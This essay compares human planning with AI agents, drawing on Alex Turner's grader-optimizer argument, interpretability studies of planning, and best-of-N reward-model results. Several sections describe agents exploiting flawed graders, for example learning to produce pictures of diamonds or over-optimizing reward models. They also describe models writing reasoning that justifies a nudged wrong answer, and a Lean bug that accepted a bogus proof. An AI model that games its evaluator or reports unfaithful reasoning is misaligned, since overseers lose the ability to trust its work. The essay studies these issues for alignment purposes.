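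The last row of the table matters most for Alex Turner's claim about how people plan, but none of the experiments described here tested it. A researcher could show people that photographs of empty beaches raise their ratings of a trip without making the trip any better, then let them search a long list of trips, with or without photographs, and book one. It would be stronger evidence of deliberate exploitation if people looked for trips with such photographs after learning about this flaw in their judgement, and then booked trips that they enjoyed less. The share of people who did this would give a rate of deliberate exploitation, which can't be worked out from the number of students who hand in their theses late. Choosing to see the photographs would prove little by itself, because a person can enjoy a picture and still allow for its effect.

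## Do people plan in order to satisfy their own judgement, or only with its help?

Since nobody has run an experiment like the one with the beach photographs, the case that people don't look for plans they would overrate rests mostly on argument. Turner made that argument in several essays and in long exchanges with their readers. It has three premises:

1. People use their evaluations to choose between plans, but a high evaluation is not what they are trying to get.
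2. Someone who wants a result would not want whichever plan scores highest among all possible plans, because that plan would probably owe its score to an error.
3. People choose what to think about as well as what to do, so they steer away from thoughts that they expect to deceive them.

Turner concludes that people overrate plans by accident and that these accidents are rarely extreme.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting to believe in them

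In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner illustrates the difference in aim with two men called Bill. One finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, spends a few more seconds looking for a better idea, and skips a line of thought that he expects to waste time. He evaluates his ideas in order to get the diamonds back. The second Bill, unlike the first, is a grader-optimizer, because he wants only to believe that he has diamonds. As a boy he briefly fooled himself by imagining that he went to school and also owned lots of diamonds. Later he studies psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better.

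Turner thinks nobody should want the top-scoring plan because of how he understands valuing something. On his view, a person who values sweets has thousands of small learned responses, such as reaching for sweets when she sees them and looking for some when she is hungry. These responses lead her to sweets in ordinary life, but they don't add up to a score that is reliable for every imaginable plan. The plan that triggered them most strongly might not include any sweets. Turner suspects that if he searched all possible plans for the one his own values responded to most, he would end up twitching on the floor.

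The claim about steering away from deceptive thoughts follows from treating thinking as a kind of action. If a woman's wish to learn affects whether she opens a book, it can also affect whether she spends the next five minutes on an idea. Turner gives the example of a man who is kind to his wife except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he can avoid the house.

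He can do so only because he knows what the house does to him. People often don't know where their judgement fails. Students and managers in the experiments on selection error didn't discount their favourite options, and the students who predicted when they would finish their projects gave little thought to possible problems. People may want not to be fooled and still do little to prevent it. So the claim that people steer away from deception has less support than the claim that they don't seek it, and Turner needs both claims to conclude that extreme errors are rare.

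### When one motive deceives another

Turner accepts that people can badly misjudge a plan without seeking out the error. For example, he might pass over the best of three research projects because he was grumpy when he considered it. He knows of no way to avoid selection error entirely.

Turner also describes a case in which one of a person's desires does lead her to look for a justification that appeals to another. Suppose someone wants a golden laptop and also wants to help others. Her desire for luxury leads her to think of the purchase as a way to stimulate the economy, because then it also appeals to her wish to help. Turner suggests that people usually call this motivated reasoning. He expects it to disappear in agents intelligent enough to reach a settlement among their own motives.

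This is a large concession. The argument about the economy occurs to her because it will satisfy her wish to help, whether or not anyone benefits, which is very close to exploiting her own evaluation. Turner can still say that she, as a whole person, is aiming at a laptop rather than a high evaluation. But she has searched for a plan, or at least a description of one, that part of her would overrate.

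An observer could look for the difference in how she responds when a friend convinces her that the purchase won't help the economy. She will drop the plan if she wanted to help, but if her real motive is luxury, she will probably come up with another reason to buy, perhaps that gold lasts longer.

### More ideas, and more bad ones

Dai's objection starts from his own experience. The more plans he considers and the more widely he searches, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also to be taken in by a terrible one. He thinks he can either choose more carefully where and how long to search, or improve his judgement so that a wide search becomes safer. He tries to improve his judgement by looking for patterns in his own and other people's mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas, studying philosophy and talking to selected people.

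Dai infers the risk, without measuring it, from things he once rated highly and later regretted, from watching other people do obviously crazy things, and from the fact that propaganda persuades people, himself included. He reasons that if other people's bad ideas can persuade him, his own probably can too.

Turner's impression that he considers three plans at most seems to answer this, but a person plans many times. Suppose that one in a million of the plans that occur to a woman is a disaster she would find convincing. If she considers three plans at a time, ten times a day for fifty years, she will consider

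$$3 \times 10 \times 365 \times 50 = 547{,}500$$

plans, and the chance that at least one is such a disaster is about 42%. If she steers away from nine in ten of the dangerous ideas before taking them seriously, as Turner thinks people do, the chance falls to about 5%. But if she steers away equally well and considers a hundred plans at a time, it rises to 84%. The figures are invented, and most plans for going to the shops can't end in disaster. They do show that both men could be right about their own point. Good motives reduce the risk from each idea, and wider search increases the number of ideas.

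In the comments on Turner's first essay, Dai and Turner had already argued about how common dangerous ideas are. Dai pointed out that people often fall for scams and invent or join cults and "crazy ideologies". Turner replied that most of these cases involve other people who have shaped an idea to win over their victims. Being easily persuaded by others doesn't necessarily make a person a danger to herself.

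Dai answered that many destructive religions, ideologies and philosophies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves, though he said Scientology might be an exception. He cited Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing they would board a spacecraft. The followers had learned this belief from someone else, which fits Turner's explanation, but their leader died with them, so he had presumably convinced himself.

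Turner said that this argument raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. He added that major religions have probably become persuasive because the versions that spread best survived, without anyone designing them to deceive. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the first person believed an idea that later spread.

We can't tell from history how often people talk themselves into disaster without help. A destructive idea that convinces thousands of people gets recorded, while one that ruins only its inventor usually doesn't. The known cases may therefore exaggerate the importance of persuasion by others. They also make people look more gullible than they are, because nobody records the bad ideas that people briefly considered and rejected.

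In all of Dai's cases, evidence of a mistake is slow to arrive. An inventor who designs a bad wing finds out when she tests it, but someone with a mistaken theory of the afterlife may never find out. If people depend on results to correct their judgement, honest motives will protect them from error much less well on such questions.

Dai also compared the individual planner with people who fund charitable projects. These funders read many proposals, some written to exploit their weaknesses, and respond by making their evaluation harder to fool, yet nobody says they are bound to fail. Turner agreed that this response is sensible in a world where some people are after status and power, but said that nobody designing a system from scratch should put such applicants into it. His own account of the golden laptop, though, implies that a person already has something like these applicants in her head.

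### Where using a judgement becomes optimizing it

Dai asked whether someone who searches widely, having improved her judgement enough to do so safely, should count as a grader-optimizer after all. Turner said she shouldn't, because her search is still a means to something else. His test was whether she would strongly want to receive the plan she would rate highest of all. He said she wouldn't. She might be curious about it, but she wouldn't want to carry it out just because of its rating.

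Turner wrote a short program to show how a planner could value diamonds without being a grader-optimizer. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes, accepts the first that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought this looked like an ordinary search for plans that an evaluator rates highly, and asked what would have to change to make it a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that the program would have to predict how its own diamond evaluator would respond to a plan, instead of how many diamonds the plan would produce. It would also need to have learned to generate plans that affect the evaluator. He admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction and that none of his definitions seemed sufficient.

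A person faces the same difficulty. "Would this be a good week?" and "Would I expect this to be a good week?" are different questions, but she uses the same judgement to answer both, so she gets the same answer. Her answers can differ only when she considers that her judgement might be wrong. If she never does, she can't deliberately exploit its mistakes, but she also can't protect herself from them.

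A commenter on Turner's first essay gave a formula that treats the difference as one of degree. Let p(x) be the probability that a person would adopt plan x if she simply went with what came to mind, and let U(x) be her rating of it. If she chooses so as to get high ratings but pays a cost for departing from her usual ideas, the probability that she adopts x is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{U(x)}.$$

Suppose that she rates all her usual plans 8, and that a delusional plan would come to mind only once in a billion times. If she rates the delusional plan 10, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7, and she will almost never adopt it. If she rates it 30, the factor is e²², or about 3.6 billion, and she will adopt it 78% of the time. Her usual ideas therefore protect her from mild overrating but not from extreme overrating. Charles Foster, another commenter, accepted the mathematics as roughly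 right, but pointed out that drawing one plan from such a distribution is not the same as searching for the highest-rated plan.

Much of the exchange is easier to follow with motive and the number of plans kept apart:

| | Compares three plans | Compares thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a good result | Errors are accidental and usually small | Errors are accidental but may be large, and she would correct them if she could |
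| Wants a high rating | She can exploit only the flaws that three plans offer | She can find the worst flaws in her judgement and has no reason to correct them |

Turner mostly argues that people belong in the top row, while Dai mostly argues that the top-right cell is more dangerous than Turner allows. Experiments in which people report considering two to four options are evidence only about the columns.

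### Where do the three plans come from?

In the comments on Turner's second essay, Shah objected that comparing only two or three plans doesn't by itself make a planner safer. The plans are presumably not random, so some process has already selected them, and the danger may lie in that process. Shah was writing about AI systems, but the objection applies equally to people.

Suppose a thousand ideas for a trip pass through a woman's mind too quickly for her to notice, and she becomes aware of only the three she rates highest. Her favorite of the three is the same trip she would have picked from all thousand. With ordinary errors, as calculated earlier, she overrates it by about 2.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 if the three trips had been chosen at random.

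The error is smaller if she uses one standard to think of options and a different one to choose among them. The dinner study found roughly this. People thought of foods they generally liked, then chose among them by suitability. The second judgement can correct mistakes in the first unless both contain the same mistake, as when her fondness for beaches affects both which trips she thinks of and how she rates them.

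Shah considered several reasons why the first few plans might be safe after all:

- They may resemble plans whose results the planner has already seen. Shah agreed that this would help, but only until the planner needs something really new. Fire commanders can trust their first idea at a house fire for this reason, and had to compare options at the oil pumping station.
- They may come from a safe subset of all plans, but someone would have to say what this subset is and why the plans come from it.
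- Good values may have selected them. Then everything depends on how the planner acquired those values, and whether they are slightly wrong.
- Nothing may have selected them very strongly, in which case they are unlikely to be very good plans either.

Turner answered that the plans people think of depend on what they have learned to pursue. An animal-welfare campaigner and a businessman think of different plans, rather than just rating the same plans differently, because they have spent years learning to get different things. Someone who had been rewarded for raising an evaluator's output would readily think of ways to fool it. Turner argued that people have instead learned to pursue happiness itself, rather than high ratings from an inner judge of happiness, so they seldom think of plans to fool that judge. Shah replied that the argument then depends on what the planner was rewarded for,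 which Turner's comparison of motives had left out.

Turner's own story about the schoolboy casts some doubt on this history. The boy's daydreams about a video game are rewarding in themselves, so they lead to more daydreams. If pleasant thoughts can reinforce themselves this way, a person could also learn to think of plans because they are pleasant to contemplate. Results counteract this when they come quickly, as they do with dinner, but much less when a plan takes ten years, because the person can enjoy thinking about it long before finding out whether it works.

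### What would someone who wanted high ratings do?

Researchers could turn Turner's question about the highest-rated plan into an experiment. A computer could learn a person's taste from a few hundred of her ratings, then search millions of descriptions of trips for the one she would rate highest. The researchers would tell her that nobody had checked whether this description was accurate, and offer her either that trip or the best of three that someone had checked. If she cares only about the rating, she should take the unchecked trip even after hearing how the computer found it, but if she wants a good week, she should be suspicious of it. Choosing it wouldn't prove that she wanted a high rating, though, because she might not understand how misleading such a search can be. The researchers would have to explain this and make sure she believed them.

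People also differ in how they act when they could check a plan. Someone who wants to keep a high rating for their plan has a reason to avoid any check that might lower it, while someone who wants a good result should welcome an easy check before committing. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel that could show their favourite wings to be useless, and the fire commander abandoned his plan when the room felt wrong. These cases show that people sometimes put the result ahead of a plan they like, but both are famous partly because the people were right. The students who gave little thought to possible delays behaved more like someone protecting a high rating, but carelessness or the effort of imagining everything that could go wrong would explain this equally well.

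The second Bill's behaviour would be much harder to explain in any other way, because he studies his own mind to deceive it. People do sometimes arrange to feel better about something, for example by taking a plan to a friend who will approve of it rather than one who will criticize it. But a person may want encouragement to carry out a plan she has good reason to believe in. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to find out whether she still avoids the critic while she is undecided, when criticism would be most useful.

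## How do trained AI agents plan?

An AI agent is a system that takes repeated actions towards a goal. Most current agents use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. It can also learn to run other programs or search files. Psychologists have to infer what a person is planning from her choices, her eye movements and what she tells them. With an AI agent, researchers can also record every step of the computation and rerun it with one part changed.

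An agent built on a language model can plan in three places. The model can form a plan internally before any of it appears in the output. It can also write a plan in the reasoning text that many models produce before they act. Finally, the software around the model can do part of the planning by collecting many attempts and keeping those that pass a test. Researchers need separate evidence for each place, because an agent could follow a plan it never wrote down, or write one down and ignore it.

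### Reading a plan and changing it

Language models and many game-playing agents are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers, called the network's activity here. Researchers look for a plan in this activity by guessing what a plan would have to contain, then training a probe, a very simple formula for predicting that content from the activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the information, but the network may not be using it. So researchers also alter the activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

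*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a procedure for searching ahead. Researchers call this model-free training. The term describes only how the agent learned. The trained network may choose by cached values alone, or it may have learned to look ahead.

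The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would include the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square: up, down, left, right or never. For each of these five answers, the probe has a list of 32 weights, w, which it multiplies by the square's activity, g, and adds up:

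$$\text{score} = w \cdot g.$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. The researchers trained other probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square. Both kinds predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

These routes took time to form. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the predictions kept improving. In some games, a route grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and several routes grew at the same time. Building a route from both ends saves work for the same reason a midpoint does, though people in the clicking experiments preferred to work forwards. In other games, the agent began with a direct route that was blocked and replaced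 it with a longer one. That looks like evaluation, but the evidence is a set of selected examples.

The evidence that the plan drives behaviour is stronger. Adding an answer's weights to the activity always raises that answer's score. For example, if the activity were just (1, 2) and the weights for "left" were (0.5, 1), the score would be 2.5. Adding the weights would change the activity to (1.5, 3) and raise the score to 3.75. Bush and colleagues used this method to change the agent's plan in 200 puzzles that had a short route and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one.

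The agent then walked the long way and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. The same change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, while random changes of similar size worked in 4% to 34%. The researchers had marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. It therefore seems to have formed a new plan instead of just following the arrows.

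So a network can learn model-based control, or something close to it, from rewards alone. This network had an unusual advantage, because its memory had the same shape as the board. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment. They also mention a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which found that a chess-playing network looks ahead but did not investigate planning more broadly.

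### The rhyme before the line

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. When it writes rhyming verse, it might therefore choose the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

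To see how it got there, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model, which breaks its activity down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognizable thing, such as the word "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into the model's activity on 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

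So the model can choose an ending in advance and write towards it. This is less than planning in the strict sense, because the experiment doesn't show the model imagining what would follow from each ending and comparing their value. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems, though their tools may have missed some. They say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are the successes.

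Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download. Studies from 2026 found more of it in larger models but differ on how much there is. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the largest model of each family, a probe could identify the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme.

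In the model Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the other poem's rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the largest Qwen and Llama models it almost never did, although the probe could read the rhyme there too. These models kept using the last word of the first line instead. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models had the same plan. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of poems, with results between 40% and 90%, but the contrast with the other two models is clear.

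Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more favorable conclusion about planning after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line could change the second line's rhyme in all the models. It also changed the middle of the second line. For example, one model's line went from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

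Changing the model's activity at the word that sets the rhyme may just change the task, as if the model had misread "wing" as a word that rhymes with "light". Even a model that hadn't planned an ending would then produce a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that word.

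*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans a word only if something in its activity causes it to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Among five Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an". Switching off its features for "accountant" made it do worse, and strengthening such features in the models that had failed made them do better.

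The same models planned much less when writing rhyming couplets. They wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme, then retrieved its sound from the first line as they neared the end. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. They conclude that planning several words ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

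They suggest that the usual training does little to make a model plan. A model that learns by predicting existing text is given the correct next word even after a wrong guess, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions, like the Sokoban player, does have to. If they are right, agents trained by reward on long tasks should plan more internally than these models do. Nobody has shown this yet for the most capable agents, and the tools for studying them may not be good enough to do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, describes a gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it.

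### Plans in writing

Unlike a rhyme, which requires the model to keep one word in mind, repairing a large program may take hundreds of actions. For such tasks, agents usually write down their reasoning. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several forms this can take. The model can write a single chain of steps, or it can write several possible next steps, continue the promising ones and return to an earlier point if they fail. The second method amounts to searching a decision tree. During training that rewarded good results, the model DeepSeek-R1 began to check its own work and backtrack.

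The method in *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how hierarchical decomposition works in an agent:

1. The model writes a complete list of subgoals for the task.
2. It attempts only the first. If that is too large for a single action, it writes a new list for that subgoal, and continues in this way until it reaches something it can do.
3. It reads the result of the action.
4. The software shows the model what remains of the larger plan, and the model revises it before continuing.

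Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen. An agent making a sandwich might have slicing the lettuce, which takes three cuts, as its first subgoal, and then find an onion on the cutting board. It has to add a step for moving the onion while keeping track of its goal of making the sandwich. The minimum number of actions ranged from 10 to 57 across recipes, or from 21 to 82 when some steps, such as cooking, took time and the agent could do something else meanwhile.

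The software adds the plan to the model's input again because the model can process only a limited stretch of recent text. On a long task, a plan from the beginning can fall outside that stretch, much as a person can lose her place in a sequence she is imagining. With one attempt per recipe, ReCAP improved results by 32% in the simpler kitchen and 29% in the one with waiting times. The agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so these figures don't indicate what current agents can do.

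An agent using ReCAP writes out one list at a time, while agents using branching methods write out more. In both cases, the number of written options is an imperfect measure of how many the agent considered. The poem about the carrot, for example, contains only "rabbit", although "habit" was also a candidate. People's reports of which meals they considered can also omit options.

It is also hard to tell whether a written plan drives what the agent does. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned this explanation from human descriptions of addition, although it had learned a different method for doing the sum.

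That explanation came after the answer, but reasoning written beforehand can mislead too. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. The models had apparently settled on the answer first and then written reasoning that led to it, as a model does when it picks a rhyme before writing the line.

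These were short questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing any reasoning. Written plans probably matter more on long tasks, where the text is the agent's main record of what it has done and still has to do. The improvement with ReCAP supports this, since a main feature of the method is keeping the plan in the model's context. But ReCAP also changes how the agent divides up the task, and the text may help by restating the goal even if the details don't affect what the model does. A more direct test would be to replace one subgoal in the list with another and see which one the agent pursues, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

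### Many attempts and a checker

Software can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep an answer that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An agent that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts are less independent, because copies of one model tend to have the same gaps. If the model never generates the necessary idea, all 50 attempts will fail.

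The checker also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts at the problem above, it accepts 50 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 72% of the time. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, it accepts about 20 wrong answers for every correct one, so an accepted answer is right only 5% of the time. More attempts don't improve these percentages, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. This is another case of selection error, and the best protection against it is a nearly perfect checker.

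Mathematicians have such a checker in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. *Prove2Me* (2026), by the Columbia University research group DAPLab, reports that they also duplicated each other's work. DAPLab had developed a platform that solved this problem. It keeps a shared map of the theorems and how they depend on each other, and agents use the map to choose what to prove next. An agent that needs a theorem can rely on its statement without reading the proof, which averages hundreds of lines. The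 parts of the project therefore affect each other about as little as the insulated rooms in Herbert Simon's building.

Checking each part separately also stops errors from accumulating. Suppose that each of the 29,500 theorems had a one in 1,000 chance of containing an unnoticed mistake. The chance that the whole proof was sound would be

$$0.999^{29{,}500} \approx 1.5\times10^{-13}.$$

Because Lean checks every theorem, a mistake usually requires only another attempt. The agents seem to have needed many attempts. They produced about six billion tokens, or about 460 for every line of the finished proof. A line of code normally contains far fewer, so the rest must have been reasoning, messages and discarded work. But the agents used 29,500 of the 30,300 theorems they proved.

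People supplied the outline of the plan. The agents followed mathematicians' published simplification of Wiles's proof, and the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them which part to do next. The agents did the rest of the decomposition and all of the proving.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A checker can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the agents had proved the theorem as mathematicians had already stated it in Lean's main library.

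### How long a task can agents complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. Its original results showed that the length of task the leading models could complete was doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these results in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

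An agent can complete longer tasks without planning further ahead. For example, it can write part of a program, test it and fix what fails, looking only a short way ahead at any point, as people did in the physical puzzles with falling tools. How long a task it can complete depends on how well planning, testing and correction work together, and we can't tell from METR's results how much each contributes.

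Agents do worse when nobody can check an answer quickly. In other tests by METR, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that training by reward is easier when a computer can check the results, as it can in coding and mathematics.

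### Agents beside people

The table compares people with the agents described here. The human figures come from short laboratory tasks, and the last column describes only the Fermat project.

| | People | Inside a network | Written plan | Team with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of options | Mostly what has worked before | Patterns learned in training | The model's own text, revised after each result | A published proof for the outline, agents for the details |
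| Breadth | Two to four reported options | Several routes at once in Sokoban, two known candidates in the carrot poem | One list at a time in ReCAP, more with branching methods | Dozens of agents working in parallel |
| Depth | About one step in a new game, several with practice | A whole route in Sokoban, at most a line of verse in language models | Dozens of actions, in outline | 29,500 linked theorems |
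| Evaluator | The person's own judgement, then results | Learned in training and hard to isolate | The same model, helped by the results of its actions | Lean |

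## Does what is true of human planners carry over to AI agents?

If Alex Turner is right, people plan well enough to build aeroplanes and prove theorems without searching for plans that fool their own judgement, so a capable AI agent needn't search for such plans either. Turner was answering people who assumed that any sufficiently intelligent planner would search all possible plans for the one it rates highest.

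If people plan as Turner thinks they do, they are an example of capable minds that plan this way, which is enough to show that such minds are possible. That doesn't show that training will produce one.

### What training would have to get right

Turner thinks reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. When trainers reward an agent for reaching a diamond, training strengthens whatever computations led it there. If those computations amounted to "there is a diamond on the left, so go left", the agent will learn to seek diamonds, even if it has no concept of reward. People likewise come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

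Rohin Shah replied that trainers can strengthen the wrong thing without noticing. If an agent produces pictures of diamonds and its trainers reward it because they mistake the pictures for real diamonds, the agent may learn to want pictures of diamonds. It will then work just as hard for the wrong result, even though it doesn't care how anyone rates the pictures and so isn't a grader-optimizer.

Another commenter argued that an agent aimed at diamonds is still more promising than one aimed at ratings. An agent that wants high ratings will produce diamonds only if the grader can't be fooled by any plan the agent can invent. Designers of an agent that wants diamonds don't need such a grader, although they still have to instil the right goal. Shah accepted the logic but thought both difficulties arise because people can't accurately judge an AI system's plans. If trainers can't judge the plans,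 they will reward the wrong ones, and the agent won't learn to want diamonds.

Shah acknowledged that a grader might be good enough for training but not good enough to withstand an agent trying to fool it. The difference could matter a great deal, because a grader used only in training has to judge the plans that come up there, while one facing such an agent has to judge the most misleading plans the agent can find. The exchange includes no evidence of how accurate either grader would need to be.

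The human case doesn't provide that evidence, because people learn much of what they value from results. A cook who makes a bad dinner, for example, learns that it's bad by eating it. An AI agent often learns from a grader's score instead, and if the grader gives bad work a high score, training will teach the agent to produce more of it.

### What happens when thinking is cheap

People compare few plans at least partly because thinking takes effort. In the cost-of-thinking model, an ideal planner examines another possibility only if the likely improvement is worth the effort. This reasoning doesn't depend on the planner's motives, so a planner with equally good motives should compare more plans if thinking takes it less effort.

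Suppose a planner's errors in judging plans are as large as the real differences between them, and evaluating each plan takes effort worth a tenth of a standard deviation of plan value. If the planner has to decide in advance how many plans to compare, it should compare four. A fifth would improve its choice by only 0.094 standard deviations on average, not quite enough to justify the effort of evaluating it. If each evaluation takes a thousandth of the effort, the best number rises to roughly 2,000. The chosen plan is then about 1.7 standard deviations better than with four, but the planner overrates it by about 2.4 standard deviations instead of 0.7.

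AI agents are closer to the second situation. They can rate a written plan quickly, and their operators can run many copies in parallel. Testing whether a plan works hasn't always sped up as much. A computer can test a program in seconds, but a new drug proposed by an agent still needs trials in patients. Where tests are slow, an agent can therefore compare far more plans for each real result than a person can, and its choices depend more on unchecked estimates.

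Other features of human planning should carry over better because they don't depend on slow thought. For example, a good midpoint reduces the work for any planner. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean divided the job into thousands of linked theorems.

Both people and agents also draw their options from past experience. The dishes a cook thinks of first have mostly turned out well before, and a language model proposes plans that its training has made likely. In both cases, experience should keep most bizarre plans from coming up. This protection is weaker if the experience was misleading, as it can be for an agent, because training strengthens plans that scored well whether or not they were good. Sampling more plans from the agent also weakens the protection, because it brings up rarer ideas, which the agent's experience supports least.

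### Keeping the best of many answers

Researchers can use best-of-N sampling to measure the effect of comparing more options. A model writes N answers to the same question, an evaluator (often a reward model) rates them, and the software keeps the highest-rated one.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that optimizing against such a model can raise the predicted reward while real quality falls. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites their work for the finding that the chosen answers can get worse when N is too large.

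Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain how quality can rise and then fall. Rank a model's possible answers by rating, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of the answer that the software keeps is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

As N grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest ratings. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time.

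Suppose a reward model rates computer programs. Of the programs in the lower half of the ratings, 50% work. Of those in the upper half, 80% work, except in the top 1%. Only 20% of the programs there work, because they share some feature that the reward model overrates. The formula gives these results.

| Programs compared | Chance that the chosen program works |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 64 | 52% |
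| 256 | 25% |

The ratings are useful for nearly all programs, so a test on ordinary pairs would probably miss the flaw. But a search among hundreds of programs finds it almost every time.

To see how common such flaws are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on public collections of 32 answers per question. The questions covered five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth of the ratings were at least as likely to be correct as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two programs, and was right 5.9 percentage points less often when choosing among 32. Choosing by the ratings of three other models was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than picking a program at random.

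In a separate experiment, a small language model from 2024 wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline in correctness when they received both the question and the answer. When one of them, Tulu, received only the answers, correctness peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The decline was no longer clear when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual format, so the missing question can't fully explain it.

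Declines were therefore uncommon in these tests and occurred mainly in programming. But agents can generate many more answers than the tests used. A flaw confined to the top thousandth of ratings has little effect until N approaches a thousand, so good results with 32 answers don't show what would happen with 10,000.

Gui and colleagues also tried limiting the search. They used half of the questions to choose a maximum number of answers, N, for each combination, then tested it on the other half. In the six failing combinations, the limit raised correctness by about 9 percentage points over always using 32 answers. A person who considers only three plans has a similar limit, though they didn't choose it.

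### When the checker is exact

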